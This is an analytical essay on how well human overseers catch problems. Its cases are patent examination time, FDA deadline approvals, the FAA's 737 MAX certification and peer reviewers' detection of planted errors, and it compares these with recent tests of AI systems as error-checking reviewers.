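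Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, studied 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided up to July 2012. Examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average, including the search and any arguments with the applicant's lawyer. The patent office allots more hours in complex fields. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the allotment by roughly 10 to 15%, so a GS-14 examiner gets about half the time she would have had for the same application at GS-7.

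The table gives the hours for applications about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. The last two columns cover all fields and compare examiners with themselves at GS-7.

| Grade | Hours per application (AI field) | Change in grant rate since GS-7 | Change in examiner's share of cited prior art since GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.8 points | −0.2 points |
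| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 points | −1.3 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 points | −2.9 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 points | −3.7 points |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.1 points | −4.0 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 points | −4.0 points |

To isolate the effect of time, Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would not have isolated it, because those who stay at the patent office for years may have been lenient from the start. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of eight to fifteen examiners in the same field, so promotion should not change the kind of application an examiner receives. As a check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether applicants were large or small organisations, which an examiner cannot influence. The mix was almost identical from GS-12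 upwards but shifted slightly at the lower grades.

The timing of the changes suggests that the experience examiners gain as they rise does not make them more lenient. An examiner's grant rate jumps at promotion and eventually falls if she stays at the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, it is roughly seven points below her starting rate at that grade. Higher pay does not explain the jumps either, since pay rises within a grade don't lead examiners to grant more patents.

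Overall, examiners granted 68% of applications. The grant rate rises by 19 points between GS-7 and GS-14 in the simplest comparison and by 9 to 14 points in stricter ones. An examiner whose time had been halved would therefore grant between 90 and 190 more patents per 1,000 applications. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as many hours as those at GS-7 get would lower the office's grant rate by about 14 points. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports their later estimate that doubling examination times would lower it by 19 points.

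Examiners also seem to search less when they have less time. On average, they contributed 54.5% of the prior art cited in granted patents, and applicants contributed the rest. The examiners' share fell by four percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. This is a crude measure of searching, because it leaves out refused applications and counts references instead of hours. A second sign is that obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points as a share of examiners' grounds for rejection. Obviousness rejections take the longest to prepare, because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents.

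Weaker supervision could also explain the rise in the grant rate. At their last two promotions, examiners gain the authority to sign decisions without a senior colleague's review, and they may become careless as a result. But in the simplest comparison, their grant rate had already risen by 13.5 points before they gained any of that authority. The data cannot rule out that supervisors had informally relaxed their checks before then.

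The data also do not show how many of the extra patents were invalid. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. But if examiners at GS-7 refuse too many good applications, some of the extra grants were improvements. The evidence on quality is mixed. Owners were less likely to pay to renew patents that examiners had granted at higher grades, but later patents cited those from GS-14 about as often as those from GS-7. Other examiners with plenty of time would have to review a sample of the same applications to find out which grants were mistakes.

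### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Before 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, could take as long as it liked to review a drug. Congress then let it charge companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return the agency had to meet a deadline for nine in ten drugs. The deadline is six months for drugs that promise a significant improvement. For most others it was twelve months at first and ten after 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

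Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline caused more safety problems later, and FDA officials disputed this. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with data from a longer period. It first showed that the deadlines had changed when the FDA made decisions. Under the six-month deadline, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending drug in the sixth month of its review as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines.

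They then compared 337 new drugs, separating those the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline from the rest. The odds of a later black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the drug's label, were 3.27 times as high for the drugs approved near a deadline. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but this estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32.

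Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels at the end of reviews. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before a committee of outside advisers. This may have been especially true of drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, but only one of two statistical models found a significant difference.

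However, nobody randomly assigned drugs to the last two months of review. Difficult drugs may take the whole review period and also cause more trouble later, no matter how carefully the FDA reviews them. Carpenter and colleagues tried to compare similar drugs, but could match them only on characteristics they had data for. Later warnings are also a poor measure of what reviewers overlooked. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients will probably not include a single case for reviewers to find.

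In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study and rejected its conclusion. They reported several clear errors in the data and said the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables. After they corrected the data and added variables, the link between time limits and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's reply to the 2008 article, so they were defending an established position, though that doesn't make their corrections wrong. Because the two sides disagree about both the data and the method, the large odds ratios deserve little confidence.

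In a Cato Institute research brief, Cohen, Gurun and Li report similar haste where no formal deadline applied, using drug approvals from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Regulators gave 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than twice the share of an average month, and also approved more drugs at the end of each month and before national holidays. The authors think regulators want to clear their pending work. Drugs approved in these busy periods later had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, even compared with other drugs for the same disease.

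Cohen and colleagues also found that the December drugs were no harder to review, judging by their chemical and functional novelty, and that companies in the United States had not timed their applications to get a December decision. These findings make haste a more plausible cause than it is in the deadline study, although the drugs may still have differed in ways nobody recorded. Faster approval can also save lives by getting a good drug to patients sooner. Cohen and colleagues could not measure that benefit, so they do not conclude that the December approvals did more harm than good.

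### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

Patent examiners and drug reviewers at least do the checking themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegates much of this work to manufacturers' employees through Organization Designation Authorization. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

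The delegated work included plans covering the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS but handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people, and investigators identified MCAS as a contributor to both.

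Boeing designed the MCAS software for a manoeuvre at high speed, then modified it during development to act at low speed as well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how a relatively benign system became "a much more aggressive system". The review's experts came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

FAA staff who took part in flight tests knew about the change, but certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training told government investigators that they did not, according to Courthouse News. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the modifications, which greatly increased the software's power to lower the plane's nose.

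An engineer who had read everything Boeing submitted would still have struggled to understand MCAS. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes the international review's finding that those documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". The rules for modified aircraft may be part of the reason. The MAX was a new version of a model the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing had to show compliance only for the parts it changed and the parts those changes affected. The reviewers concluded that the FAA had followed this rule, but that the rule did not require anyone to analyse how everything on the aircraft interacted.

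The FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash, when some of them saw a full picture of how it worked for the first time. They could presumably have understood the software earlier, since they did once they had the information and a reason to look. Understanding it was not enough to prevent a second crash. The Ethiopian aircraft went down on 10 March 2019, while Boeing was still redesigning the software with a target date of 12 April.

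### Delegation and concealment

In 2021, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published an audit of the certification. It concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. How to prevent this from happening again depends on whether the FAA chose not to look or Boeing kept information from it.

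The FAA's engineers had not worked through the safety assessments themselves because the agency had delegated that work to Boeing employees. The agency could still have learned what mattered from these employees if the delegation scheme had secured their loyalty to it, but they worked for a company that wanted its aircraft approved. The international review cited "undue pressures" on them, according to AINonline (2019), and the watchdog found that the scheme did not make them independent enough.

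Boeing concealed some information that the FAA could not have found by reading Boeing's file more carefully. Boeing assumed that a pilot could respond within about four seconds if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. In simulators its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds, and Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The FAA's rules did not require Boeing to disclose this. The agency could have required manufacturers to report such results, so it was partly responsible for not knowing.

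Boeing did not submit the documents for the change to MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change anyway, but the information did not reach the agency's certification engineers. Either better disclosure by Boeing or better communication inside the FAA could have informed them.

The official inquiries largely agree about what the FAA didn't know, but disagree about why. House investigators accused Boeing of playing down MCAS as a new system "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny" and additional pilot training, in a passage quoted by Good Morning America. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote that report. The watchdog's summary instead emphasises communication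 gaps and weak guidance, and the international reviewers only asked whether poor communication was partly responsible. Boeing did stay silent about the simulator results, but its motive for presenting MCAS as it did is an inference.

### Which checks made approval informative

A regulator's approval is informative if the regulator would probably have refused a bad product. The patent study is good evidence that identifying bad applications takes time, because the same examiners refused fewer applications when they had fewer hours. The evidence from medicines supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. More time would have helped the FAA's engineers only if they had used it to examine MCAS, and even then the file would not have contained Boeing's simulator results.

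Regulators also benefit from talking to the people who did the work. Patent examiners send their objections to applicants and often interview the applicants' lawyers, so they can ask about anything unclear in the application. At the FAA, staff involved in flying the aircraft knew that MCAS had changed, but staff who relied on the paperwork did not. Members of the international review recommended examining whether the bureaucracy of delegation stifled such communication. However, none of these studies separately measured the effect of access to the people who did the work, and someone with something to hide may not answer candidly.

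Independent testing protects the regulator against that. Patent examiners, for example, do their own searches for prior art. US law requires applicants to disclose relevant prior art they know about, but Frakes and Wasserman cite earlier research which found that examiners rely more on what they find themselves when they reject an application. Similarly, if the FAA had put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator and triggered MCAS without warning, it could have discovered the slow reactions without Boeing's help.

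The regulator also has to control the test. Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the simulator tests of pilots' reactions that the FAA ran before letting the MAX fly again, according to a staff report for the Senate Commerce Committee that drew on whistleblowers. If a manufacturer can prepare the pilots or shape the scenario, the regulator may learn little more from the test than from the manufacturer's own paperwork.

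### Regulators' own use of AI

Regulators have begun to use AI for tasks that seem to suffer when time is short. In June 2025 the FDA announced that it had given its staff, including scientific reviewers, an AI tool called Elsa that can summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. In October 2025 the US patent office announced a pilot in which an AI system searches for prior art and sends the applicant a list of the results before an examiner takes up the application. Neither announcement included a measurement of how well reviewers understood the applications they decided.

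The effect will depend heavily on what happens to the time saved. Suppose an AI search saves an examiner at GS-14 ten hours on each application. If she can spend those hours comparing the invention with what the search found, her decisions might become more like those she made at GS-7. If the office instead cuts her allotment by ten hours, she gets a longer list of documents but no more time to decide whether combining the earlier inventions would have been obvious.

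The patent office is well placed to measure this because it already assigns most applications at random and records the outcomes. It could give the AI tool to a random half of its examiners, keep everyone's hours the same, and have other examiners re-examine a sample of the decisions without knowing who had used the tool. Counting the prior art examiners cite would no longer be enough, since the tool can add references the examiner has barely read.

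AI could help FAA engineers review a system whose description is scattered across many documents. A tool that collected every mention of MCAS might have shown an engineer that no document analysed the system as a whole, but it could not have found the simulator results that Boeing never submitted.

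## How many errors peer reviewers find

A journal usually consults two or three reviewers about each paper, and the editor decides whether to publish it. The *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) has at least twice planted known errors in papers to see whether its own reviewers would notice them, so we know roughly what share of serious errors they reported before AI. None of the researchers who studied regulators did the same with applications.

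### What BMJ reviewers caught

The larger of the two experiments tested the effect of training reviewers. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published reports of clinical trials and put nine major and five minor errors into each. The papers were about organising medical work, such as keeping records, so reviewers did not need to know about a particular disease. Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training. One group then attended a one-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training. Reviewers received the other two papers over the next several months.

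The 607 reviewers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). They found only about one in five of the minor errors. Reviewers varied a lot: the standard deviation on the first paper was 1.9 major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), so it was fairly common to find none, or to find four or five.

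The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation. In a randomised trial, chance alone should decide which patients get which treatment. If something else influences the choice, one group may start out healthier, making the comparison unreliable. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context, perhaps because noticing them requires knowledge from outside the paper.

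Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but only for a short time. On the second paper, reviewers with the home-study package found 3.14 major errors on average and those from the workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. Six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for how well each reviewer had done at the start.

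According to Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, untrained reviewers reported spending an average of 108.5 minutes on the third paper and trained reviewers 116.9. All the groups had spent longer on the first two. A fast reader needs ten minutes to read a 4,000-word paper. It is therefore unlikely that most of these reviewers missed errors because they did not read the whole paper, though judges in Utah may have missed problems in affidavits for that reason.

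In an earlier trial, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a mean of two, or 25%. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none, according to the website HowStuffWorks.

Godlee and colleagues asked some reviewers to sign their reports and let others stay anonymous. Those who signed found 1.7 or 1.8 weaknesses on average, depending on whether they knew who the authors were, and those who did not sign found 2.1 or 1.9. The differences were not significant, so signing did not make reviewers notice more. A group that did not know it was in a study did not do significantly better or worse either. This makes it less likely that the artificial setting explains the low scores in the later trial, where everyone knew the papers were a test.

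The 29% may overstate the share of errors that a typical BMJ reviewer finds. Only about half of the reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues considered for the trial took part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 compared with 2.67), and those who never agreed to take part may have been even less careful.

### Reviewers who stop early

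Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was unknowingly one of the reviewers in a BMJ experiment with eight planted errors, probably the 1998 trial. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalls telling the journal that the paper had a number of fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. Greenhalgh listed three of the flaws and offered a fuller list, which the editors never requested. Greenhalgh is sure that many reviewers would do the same, and "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" before returning to their day job.

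Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to recommend rejecting the paper. Detection rates understate what such reviewers noticed.

Reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who thought a paper was publishable, perhaps after revision. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified its biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it. This suggests that early stopping does not explain most of the low counts. If it did, the reviewers who thought a paper was publishable should have reported more errors, because they had no reason to stop at three flaws when the authors would need the full list.

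Many reviewers were in the second group. Schroter and colleagues thought the papers were poor enough that reviewers should recommend rejection. But 30% of the reviewers who went on to a later paper did not recommend rejecting the first one, and neither did 42% of those who dropped out. For these reviewers, a low count almost certainly means they missed errors or did not see why the errors mattered. For reviewers who recommended rejection, the count is only the minimum number of errors they noticed.

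The reviewers also look better when judged by their recommendations than by their error counts, since most of them reached the right verdict on the first paper after reporting less than a third of its major errors. The right verdict may be enough for an editor who only wants to keep bad papers out. It is less useful to the authors, who can fix the three errors they were told about and send the paper to another journal with the other six still in it.

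We should not give the reviewers too much credit for their verdicts either. None of them received a sound version of the paper, so the trial does not show how many would have rejected that too. In a different experiment, Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. According to EASE's summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), reviewers were more likely to recommend the version with the positive finding. They also gave its identical methods higher marks and found fewer errors in it.

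### Readers who were told what to look for

Early stopping matters less when readers have no verdict to give. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published heart study. A discrepancy is a pair of statements that cannot both be true. In one table, for example, oxygen consumption fell from 1,546 to 1,539 ml a minute, a change of −7, but the table gave the change as −29.3. The study had passed peer review and contained 39 discrepancies that nobody had planted.

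The readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies on average, and 62% of readers found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the most commonly noticed discrepancy.

Half of these readers were medical students, and the median time they spent was 20 minutes, so they were not typical peer reviewers. But readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the errors. Many readers later said they had considered what the results meant, or compared the two groups of patients, instead of checking the numbers against each other as asked.

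The 4.7% and the BMJ's 29% come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't mean that BMJ reviewers understand papers six times as well. Noticing that 18.1% of 200 patients isn't a whole number of people is different from judging a trial's design, and a reader can understand a study well without checking its arithmetic. Still, impossible numbers can be an early sign of a more serious problem with a study.

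### The arithmetic of several reviewers

Journals rarely rely on one reviewer. If reviewers work independently and each has a 29% chance of catching an error, three reviewers will all miss it 36% of the time (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71), so at least one will catch it 64% of the time. With two reviewers, the chance of catching it is 50%, and with five it is 82%.

That calculation assumes that a reviewer is just as likely to spot an error if another reviewer has missed it. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to spot. The table shows how much this changes the result when the average reviewer still catches 29% of errors.

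| Errors in the paper | One reviewer catches | Three reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard (29% chance each) | 29% | 64% |
| Half easy (50%), half hard (8%) | 29% | 55% |
| Half easy (58%), half invisible (0%) | 29% | 46% |

In the last case, adding more reviewers would never get the journal past 50%.

None of the 260 readers of the heart study noticed that its figures implied a score of −24.8 for one patient on a scale of heart-failure symptoms that has no negative values. If each reader had had the average 4.7% chance of noticing this error, about 12 would have done so. The experiment with the positive and negative findings suggests another reason reviewers may miss the same errors. An attractive result apparently makes people less critical, and everyone who reviews the paper sees the same result.

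Extra readers can still help a great deal. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015), three scientists independently searched the same 100 trial reports, half of them retracted, for discrepancies. A fourth, more senior scientist then joined them to check the results, and the four agreed on 479 discrepancies.

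| Who found the discrepancy | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three scientists | 299 | 62% |
| Two of the three | 78 | 16% |
| All three | 69 | 14% |
| Only the senior scientist | 33 | 7% |

The three scientists together found 446 discrepancies, about twice as many as each found on average (221). All three found 69 of them, more than the roughly 47 expected if each had independently caught 46% of the total. But most of the discrepancies were each found by only one scientist. The scientists were looking specifically for contradictions and spent a median of 23 minutes on each report, so ordinary reviewers may not complement each other as well.

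It probably helps to choose reviewers who look for different things. Bruce and colleagues combined two trials, covering 105 papers at a Spanish medical journal, in which editors added a statistician to the usual reviewers for some papers. The final versions of the papers that a statistician reviewed scored 0.58 standard deviations higher for quality. Having reviewers use a checklist of what a paper should report made no clear difference. Both trials came from the same journal and research team, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

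The editor also has to act on what the reviewers report. If one reviewer mentions biased randomisation and two others praise the paper, the journal catches the error only if the editor recognises that the first is right.

### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees independently review some of the same submissions. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that in 2021 they disagreed on 23.0% of the papers.

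Committees that picked papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7% would have disagreed about only 35% of them, so those rates are not as low as they sound. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than chance, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.35. The 2014 figure was 0.31, so decisions had not become more arbitrary by 2021, even though the conference had grown a great deal.

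The disagreement is much greater among accepted papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which revisits the 2014 experiment, reports that the committees agreed on only around half of the papers they accepted, so there was about an even chance that the other committee would have rejected an accepted paper. The 2021 figures imply much the same.

Missed errors could produce disagreement on this scale. Suppose a paper with one fatal flaw goes to two committees, each with three independent reviewers who have a 29% chance of spotting it. Each committee would catch the flaw 64% of the time, and exactly one of them would catch it 46% of the time. But the committees may also have applied different standards, such as how interesting a paper's idea has to be. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, so they are better evidence that decisions are partly arbitrary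 than that reviewers fail to understand what they read.

Both experiments took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so AI-written reviews cannot be responsible for the inconsistency.

### Planted errors and AI reviewers

Researchers have recently started giving AI systems the same kind of test. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had put into AI papers. The checker did best on formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

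The researchers also ran the checker on 60 unaltered published papers and examined each of the 316 mistakes it reported. They confirmed 263 (83.2%), an average of more than four per paper, and rated 86 of these as more substantive. Human reviewers had presumably missed the confirmed mistakes or thought them too small to mention.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper, while the worst, a commercial reviewing tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a reader needs. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured. Without it, a reader can't tell whether they measured many things and reported only those that worked.

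AI systems evidently share blind spots too. If the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them. Several were versions of the same model, which makes it less surprising that they missed some of the same errors.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI systems on 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. They graded the errors from subtle to blatant, and most systems did better on the blatant ones. The choice of model made the largest difference. Given a one-sentence prompt to write a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. An editor who knows only that an AI checked a paper therefore knows very little about how many of its errors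 were likely to be found.

Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, scored highest on astrophysics. It looks up the papers an author cites and runs code to check the numbers. It caught 46.7% of the planted errors in citations, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. A reviewer without the cited paper, whether human or AI, can only rely on memory to tell whether the author has described it correctly.

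| Test | Reviewers | Planted errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 BMJ reviewers | 25% | Not measured |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | BMJ reviewers | 29% of major errors | Not measured |
| *To Err Is Human* | One AI checker | 60% | 17% of reported mistakes were not genuine |
| Litvak | Eleven AI systems | 30% to 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Twelve AI systems | 71% for the best | Rate below 10% for most systems |
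| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | Eleven AI systems | 81% for the best | Rate below 10% for most systems |

The best AI systems found more than twice the share of errors that BMJ reviewers did. They are probably now better than a typical human reviewer at finding errors of this kind, but the table cannot show by how much, because none of these researchers gave the same papers to both people and AI systems.

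The scores also depend heavily on which errors were chosen. The models caught almost all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak replaced them with harder ones, and the 71% partly reflects how hard the second set was. The BMJ's nine errors were major flaws in a trial's methods, while the subtle errors that Zubeldia and colleagues used included typos, which a human reviewer might well notice but not report.

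AI systems don't stop early, either. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many were correct. If an editor needed five minutes to assess each comment, assessing them all for one paper would take more than four hours, about twice as long as a BMJ reviewer spent on the whole review.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Their comments show some of what the rates leave out. One scientist credited an AI reviewer with noticing that the authors had reported some numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value. Another thought an AI reviewer had missed the point of a paper, which may have aimed to approach a certain level of accuracy rather than exceed it.

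### AI feedback for human reviewers

Conferences have begun to use AI alongside human reviewers. AAAI, a large AI conference, supplied AI-written reviews in a pilot for its 2026 meeting and invited authors, reviewers and organisers to rate them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses, which on the whole rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Authors know their own papers well enough to tell whether a criticism is accurate, but they are unlikely to notice an error that the review missed, since they presumably missed it themselves.

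The largest randomised trial took place at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference. An AI system read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and suggested ways to make them clearer and more useful. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that 26.6% of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their reviews, which became 80 words longer on average. Authors and reviewers also wrote longer responses in the discussion that followed, and reviewers who had received feedback were more likely to change their scores.

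None of this shows whether the reviewers found more errors. The AI system commented on reviews that people had already written, and it was meant to improve how they expressed their criticisms. A reviewer who had missed a paper's fatal flaw could follow every suggestion and produce a clearer review that still missed it. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) adds that it was unclear how the feedback had affected reviewers' sense of responsibility for what they wrote.

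*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a trial that would count errors but has no results yet. Fifty students from one laboratory would each review a paper without help and submit a final review. Half would then see AI feedback, while the other half would keep working alone for the same length of time. The researchers would measure whether the feedback helped students find major problems, and whether it also led them to raise false ones or abandon correct judgments.

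Giving both groups equal time matters because anyone who looks at a paper again may find something new. But students could still score higher by copying errors listed in the AI feedback without understanding them. Only the first review, written without help, measures what the students noticed for themselves. To find out whether AI feedback improved their comprehension, the researchers would also have to ask them to explain the errors they had added to their reviews, or give them another paper to review alone.

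## Which baseline to compare with

The BMJ's reviewers reported 29% of the major errors in a test paper. Suppose that reviewers who use AI report 25% next year. They would be missing three quarters of the errors and doing four percentage points worse than reviewers did before AI. Neither figure would show how much harm AI had done, because reviewers might have got worse without it.

### Four comparators

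Claims that oversight is poor or getting worse usually rest on one of four comparators, and the people who make them rarely say which.

| Comparator | Question it answers | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Official standard: the overseer reads and understands everything | Do overseers do what the role formally demands? | Blaming AI for a gap that existed before it |
| Past practice: what overseers did at an earlier date | Has oversight changed? | Blaming AI for everything that has changed since |
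| Best practice: the best result anyone has achieved in a similar role | How much better could oversight be? | Assuming that overseers in general used to do this well |
| Counterfactual: the same institution today without AI | What has AI changed? | Taking a small effect of AI as proof that oversight is good enough |

How far overseers fall short of the official standard depends partly on who wrote the rules. A director in Australia and a member of Congress may both approve a document they have not read, but only the director breaches a duty. There is no agreed standard for reviewing warrant applications, so de Figueiredo and colleagues compared judges with one another. They reasoned that similar applications should take judges about the same time and that large differences suggest some judges are far from the ideal, though the comparison cannot show which ones.

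Best practice shows what is possible. Jerry Kopel read every bill for 22 years, so a legislator can do it, at least in Colorado. But the best result in a group is often partly luck. Suppose that 100 reviewers each have a 29% chance of catching each of nine errors. The chance that at least one reviewer will catch six or more is 88%, so best practice would appear to be 67% or higher even though all the reviewers are equally good. De Figueiredo and colleagues left judges with fewer than 30 applications out of their comparison for this reason. Testing the top reviewer again on a different paper would show whether the first score was luck.

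Comparing AI-assisted oversight with what overseers would do without AI isolates the effect of AI, but it doesn't show whether the oversight works. If overseers would catch 5% of errors without AI and catch 4% with it, AI has done little harm, but the oversight is nearly useless either way.

### Trends that began before AI

Past practice is a poor substitute for how overseers would work today without AI, because their work was already changing. For example, Brookings' *Congressional Workload, 80th-117th Congresses, 1947-2022* (2024) reports that US laws have grown much longer since the 1940s.

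| Congress | Public laws | Total pages | Pages per law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–48 | 906 | 2,236 | 2.5 |
| 1977–78 | 634 | 5,403 | 8.5 |
| 1997–98 | 394 | 7,269 | 18.4 |
| 1999–2000 | 580 | 5,045 | 8.7 |
| 2017–18 | 442 | 7,872 | 17.8 |
| 2021–22 | 362 | 8,742 | 24.1 |

The last Congress in the table ended within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot explain the growth in pages per law. One cause is that Congress increasingly passes what the Pew Research Center describes as mammoth bills that bundle several smaller, largely unrelated ones. Because of this bundling, pages per law overstates the increase in reading for a legislator who tries to read everything. Over the whole period, pages per law rose almost tenfold, while total pages rose only about fourfold.

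How much laws appear to have lengthened depends heavily on the starting year. Laws were almost three times as long in 2021–22 as in 1999–2000, but only about a third longer than in 1997–98. They continued to grow in the next Congress, which by October 2024 had passed 106 laws totalling 2,705 pages, or about 25.5 pages each, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024). A study that compared 2018 with 2024 would find members voting on much longer laws, and without the earlier decades it would be easy to link this to AI.

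Utah's judges also had a growing workload. Police submitted about 27 warrant applications a day in 2017, 31 in 2018, 37 in 2019 and 42 in early 2020. The last figure covers only 29 days in January, so it may be unusual, but the rate also rose 17% between 2018 and 2019, the two full years in the data. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest several reasons unrelated to AI: phones and social media hold more evidence, courts and legislatures increasingly require warrants for records that technology companies keep, and the electronic system makes applying easier. Most districts have one judge on call at a time, so the extra applications usually go to that judge.

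For board packs, the earlier trend is harder to separate from the effect of AI. Pantelides's averages for large companies, 267 pages in 2023 and 294 in the 2025 report, both date from after ChatGPT's release. But ICSA's *Board packs are too long and backward looking to be properly effective* (2017) had already put the average for companies of that size above 250 pages. Hodge's *Effective board reporting*, a later undated article, puts it above 300. These averages do not rise steadily, perhaps because different companies supplied the data each time.

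Gearing-Bell reports in *Board reporting* that, across organisations of all sizes, the average board pack reached 220 pages in 2025, up 27% since 2019, and that boards held 34% more meetings a year. If both increases apply to the same company, its directors receive about 70% more pages a year. Board Intelligence's *The state of board reporting* gives a similar average length of 226 pages, up 30%. Neither source gives the share of the growth that came before 2023.

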